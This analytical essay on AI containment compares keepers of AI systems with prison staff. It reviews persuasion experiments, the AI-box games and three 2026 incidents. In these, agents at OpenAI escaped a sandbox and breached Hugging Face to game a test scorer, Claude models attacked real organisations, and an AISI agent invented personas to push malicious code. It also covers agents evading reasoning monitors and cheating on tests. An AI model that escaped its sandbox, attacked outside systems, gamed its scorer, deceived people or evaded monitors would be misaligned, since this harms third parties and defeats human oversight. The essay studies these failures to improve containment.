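The debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Coaching narrowed the AI's lead from 6.0 to 4.1 points, when each group was compared with the AI in the same study. No individual persuader in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

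The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across all the persuaders, groups that made more of these claims changed people's minds more. Participants were poor at noticing when the claims were false, which fits Bond and DePaulo's results.

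In the fourth study, participants talked with an AI or a professional canvasser and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

When the researchers contacted people from the first three studies again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. But a keeper needs to be persuaded only long enough to unlock a door, and staff who work with an AI every day would talk to it repeatedly. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations build up the effect.

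Here the capability gap affects the keeper directly rather than the barriers. The experiments are better evidence for this than Tegmark's story of the night-shift worker, but participants had no duty to resist and lost almost nothing by agreeing. Becoming more favourable to a policy is very different from breaking a rule when you might lose your job for it. The experiments also used strangers as the comparison, whereas Matt and Sweat at Dannemora had manipulated staff who knew them.

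### The AI-box games

Long before these experiments, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to test whether a boxed AI could persuade its keeper to release it. Two people chatted by text for at least two hours, one playing the AI and the other a gatekeeper who could let it out. According to *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, the AI player could not offer real bribes, and a release counted only if the gatekeeper agreed to it knowingly.

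*AI-Box Experiment* reports that Yudkowsky played the AI five times and won three. Another player, Justin Corwin, ran 26 games and also won many of them, according to LessWrong.

The games suggest, at most, that some people who expect to refuse can change their minds. Three wins in five games are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. Yudkowsky's opponents had volunteered, and he never published the conversations, so nobody can tell whether the arguments would work on a real guard. The rules also forced the gatekeeper to keep listening, while a real keeper could leave or call a colleague. Because both players were human, the games did not test a large gap in intelligence.

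### Which weaknesses grow with the gap

Good procedures can prevent many misses of rare events. A prison can rotate its watchers and use independent second checks however clever its prisoners are, though a staff shortage makes both harder. Greater capability still matters if the contained party uses it to hide things. In the screening model, suppose a skilled smuggler packs so well that bags with a threat average 1 on the scale of suspicion instead of 2. A screener with a threshold of 1.5 then misses 69 per cent of them, up from 31. Lowering the threshold would catch more threats but also stop many more harmless bags, so the keeper needs a better scanner.

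The keeper's openness to persuasion is the weakness most likely to grow. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, limiting the AI's messages to human speed and length removed its lead over coached debaters. A future system that was more persuasive word for word would keep some of its lead under those limits. A keeper could also require two people to approve any release, though Tegmark's objection that a persuasive machine might win over a whole group still applies.

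It would be better still if the people who talk to the contained party had no power to release it. But someone must be able to change that rule, and a persuasive party could try to influence that person through the staff it talks to. Whitemoor relaxed its rule on compulsory searches after the IRA prisoners objected.

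## AI agents in 2026: the same test environments, more capable models

AI testers run each new model in environments that people built with earlier models in mind. This comes close to putting increasingly able prisoners in the same cell and counting how many escape, which no prison can do. In 2026 several of the test environments failed, and the organisations that ran them published long accounts of what happened.

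Three sets of incidents are well documented, and they fit the British prison categories quite well. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July escaped. Anthropic's Claude attacked real organisations because a sandbox was open by mistake, which is something like a release in error. Agents at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, were more like absconders from an open prison, since AISI had given them internet access on purpose.

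### Warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's sandbox had no direct internet connection, but agents could fetch software from a shared internal service. According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run on 8 May received a spreadsheet task that was accidentally impossible, because it depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent spent a long time looking for a workaround and tried, without success, to reach the internet through the shared service. Four days later, another agent left a note on the service asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, partly by using what they had learned from one another.

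The company then had at least three chances to stop them:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 4 July, the agents' traffic made the service crash. The next day responders found that agents had gained an administrator's control over it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and closed the flaws they had found, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

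Early on 8 July, agents were on the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI didn't link its own agents to the attack until 20 July, after a separate alert about its internal systems.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Under the hindsight test used for Hanssen and Dannemora, the failure to act on the May sighting and the 27 June decision both count as lapses, but the flaws in the shared service don't, because nobody knew about them. Whether it was unreasonable to let the test continue in June also depends on how often similar alerts had been harmless.

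This history comes from OpenAI alone. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the earlier incidents in training or check the company's report. OpenAI's admissions are credible because it has little reason to invent missed warnings, but its list may be incomplete.

The agents also needed skill. They found several previously unknown flaws in the shared service and used login details that people had left in public. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one of Hugging Face's machines to having administrator access across several groups of machines.

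The agents' numbers also helped them. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. In the openings model, each extra agent is another try at every opening, and because these agents shared what they found, one agent's success helped all of them. Agents running an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent, carried out most of the attack. But an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar size that OpenAI sells, repeated one of the break-ins on a different machine.

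### A guard who did not exist

The agents' reason for leaving came largely from the test their keepers had set. This was ExploitGym, in which a model has to break into software through a known weakness and retrieve a secret string as proof. Of its 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and some of those are impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

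Wijk and colleagues found that the hundreds of agents that broke into Hugging Face did so mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to produce the secret strings, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built such a check.

Training had also encouraged the research model to look for such routes. In one exercise, OpenAI reports, an agent had to rebuild a program it could not see, but it got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and was rewarded. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the model.

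Keeper failures are harder to separate from the abilities and inclinations of the contained with AI agents than with prisoners, because a developer partly determines an agent's goals through training and the tasks it sets. If training rewards an agent for getting around barriers, its inclination to escape is partly a keeper failure, and so is some of its skill. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced an agent's misbehaviour.

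### Anthropic's open connection

On 30 July Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs in total. It later found a fourth incident, from January, in a batch that the first search had missed. Anthropic explains in a fuller assessment that the same outside partner had built all the environments involved. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. BTW Media names the partner as Irregular and attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

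This was plainly the keepers' failure, like the open door at the Topeka Zoo. Somebody could have checked the connection before each test, and Anthropic believes nothing would have happened if the environments had been cut off as intended. The models needed no skill to get out. Their next actions took less skill than the attack on Hugging Face, because they relied on basic weaknesses rather than unknown flaws, according to BTW Media.

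The models still behaved very differently. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task but couldn't, and then broke into real systems.

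Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation, but it has since revised that view. Its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the targets were real, and the model's behaviour hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the earlier part of the run were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

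The misconfiguration explains how models could reach the internet, but not why some of them did. The figures also don't show how often a model takes such an opportunity (q). Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but Anthropic selected the 141,006 because Claude might have had internet access in them. Estimating q would require knowing how many of those runs actually had access.

### An open prison at AISI

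The third case began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI told the public what its agents had done. AISI was testing seven models in 122 runs on simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of those runs took action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

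AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" in those conditions.

AISI accepts much of this criticism. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Both sides of the dispute could quote that sentence, because AISI was slow to review an old decision and better models made that decision more dangerous.

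Some of the warnings came from AISI. In April it reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had identified the organisation by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. On 21 July, the same day as OpenAI's disclosure, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of cyber ability. Faulty instructions contributed by leading some agents to think that no permitted solution existed. But other agents went beyond what was permitted even though they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

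| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier to the internet | A restricted shared service | None, by mistake | None, by choice |
| Skill needed to get past it | Finding unknown flaws | None | None |
| Main lapse | Let a test continue after an alert | Did not check the connection | Did not review an old decision |
| How it came to light | The victim noticed first | A search of old records | A security alert after three days |

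All three organisations have tightened their environments. OpenAI removed the shared service from its sandboxes and put two separate layers of network controls around risky tests. It also expanded its use of monitors that read agents' written reasoning, and these can now page staff at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. In the screening model, this rule lowers the threshold for acting but causes more false alarms. It would probably have stopped the test on 27 June.

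Anthropic now sets conditions that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. AISI's staff have to justify internet access for each test. They are also adding live monitoring and checking that every task has a permitted solution.

### When only the model changes

Several tests change the model and leave the setting alone. The results below show how often a model attacked something outside its task.

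| Setting | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's runs in July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% (1 of 35) |
| | Claude Mythos 5 | 21% (9 of 43) |
| AISI's simulated attack on software suppliers | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| Anthropic's replica of the Mythos 5 incident | Claude Mythos 5 | about 80% |
| | Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | about 30% |

In the July runs, none of the other five models went out of bounds. The runs were not fully independent, though, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

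The second comparison looks like the best evidence that more capable models are harder to contain, though OpenAI's overall results differ. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September as the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, and in AISI's simulation a pre-release version attacked forbidden targets almost five times as often as Sol. OpenAI reports that, across its own tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings may be correct, because AISI had switched off OpenAI's filters and tested one kind of attack, while OpenAI summarised many kinds of situation. Six days after release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Sarah Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, notes that independent tests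 also found gaps in the monitoring of Astra.

In Anthropic's replica, by contrast, the newer models did serious harm less than half as often as Mythos 5, even though Mythos 5.1, an update of it, is presumably at least as capable. Anthropic thinks changes in training made the difference. It is cautious about the result because the models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was.

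These three comparisons mostly measure what a model is inclined to do, which can change even when the model stays the same. When OpenAI ran agents through ExploitGym with the instructions and software that its customers use, the agents' tendency to attack the surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold.

Another AISI test comes much closer to measuring ability alone, because the agents have permission to attack. They try to break into a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps to complete. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reports 6 of 10 for a newer version. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK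 cyber evaluation*.

With only ten attempts, the newer version of Mythos would come out at least that far ahead about one time in five even if the two versions were equally able. Chance is a less likely explanation for the progress since Opus 4.6. But nobody defends the simulated network, so the scores don't show how the models would do against staff who notice an intruder and respond.

The chance that an agent causes a breach is the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose an old model tries in 80 per cent of runs and succeeds in 30 per cent of its attempts, which gives a 24 per cent chance of a breach. If a more capable model succeeds in 60 per cent of its attempts but tries in only 30 per cent of runs, the chance falls to 18 per cent. If it tries as often as the old one, the chance doubles to 48 per cent. Someone who looks only at the number of breaches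 could therefore conclude that capability makes containment easier, harder or neither, depending on how often each model tries.

Making agents less inclined to attack may also not be enough when a developer runs many of them. If new instructions cut the chance of an attack from 10 per cent per run to 0.1 per cent, a thousand runs would still produce one attack on average. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July.

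### Repairs that lasted two days

Dignum, Neff and Horatau can cite all three incidents as evidence for their view. At Anthropic and AISI, agents needed no skill to get online, and closing the connection would have contained them. At OpenAI, staff had traced an alert to the test two weeks before the break-in but let the test continue. Better keepers would have prevented the incidents at Anthropic and AISI and had a good chance of interrupting the one at OpenAI.

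The strongest support for Cotra's view that hardening alone loses ground comes from a few days in July. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI did what people expect of a diligent keeper, taking the shared service offline, closing the flaws it had found and reporting the vulnerability to the software's maker. Less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents got back onto the internet and then exploited a different, previously unknown flaw. OpenAI was like the keeper in the earlier example, who closes 5 openings without knowing that the building has 10 more.

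Well-designed barriers have unknown flaws too. Horatau presented web browsers as a model of layered defence. OpenAI reports that during testing, Astra found a way out of a browser's sandbox and combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control. Cotra, in a personal post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, called the attack on Hugging Face a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

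The repairs in early July left the agents connected to the same complicated service, which OpenAI removed after the break-in. Removing a connection closes even the openings nobody has found, which patching can't do. But agents, like intelligence analysts, need some access to do useful work.

A keeper who has to leave a connection in place can monitor it, though a more capable agent may be harder to monitor. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. When Anthropic tried several kinds of monitor on its own incidents, those that block an agent's actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Another kind, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. OpenAI also found that Astra could evade monitoring of its reasoning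 when testers told it to. Monitoring agents' actions therefore looks safer than relying on their explanations.

### Speed, money and publicity

Dignum blamed underinvestment. A company might underinvest because its rivals keep working while it rebuilds a sandbox. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after it found that agents had taken over the shared service. It was much stricter once the Hugging Face incident became public, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. That incident was also far more serious, so publicity may explain only part of the change. Still, the pattern resembles the British prison reforms, which also followed public failures.

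Commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation, because AISI sells nothing and also left an outdated arrangement in place. The speed of progress may matter just as much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is accelerating the company's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (uncertainty range 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI.

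Those scores measure general ability, not skill at escaping. If escape skill improves at the same pace, a keeper who used to review a sandbox once a year would have to review it about every six months to face the same amount of progress between reviews. Keepers can also use AI models to work faster, and OpenAI already has its models search its systems for weaknesses.

Anthropic has reasons both to slow down and to hurry. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September to improve its models more slowly. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported in November that the company was nonetheless speeding up, and that it planned to sell shares to the public later that month. A company that slows down alone may fall behind, which is a good argument for Cotra's proposal of rules that apply to every company.

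Competition also limits what outsiders can check. METR judged that Anthropic's August public risk report understated its acceleration, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said this information could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible reason to remove it if speed is the danger, but doing so is also good for business. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged this when he called the information commercially sensitive. For the investigation of the four incidents, Anthropic has given METR access to transcripts and allowed staff to share confidential information, under an initial agreement that runs for eight weeks.
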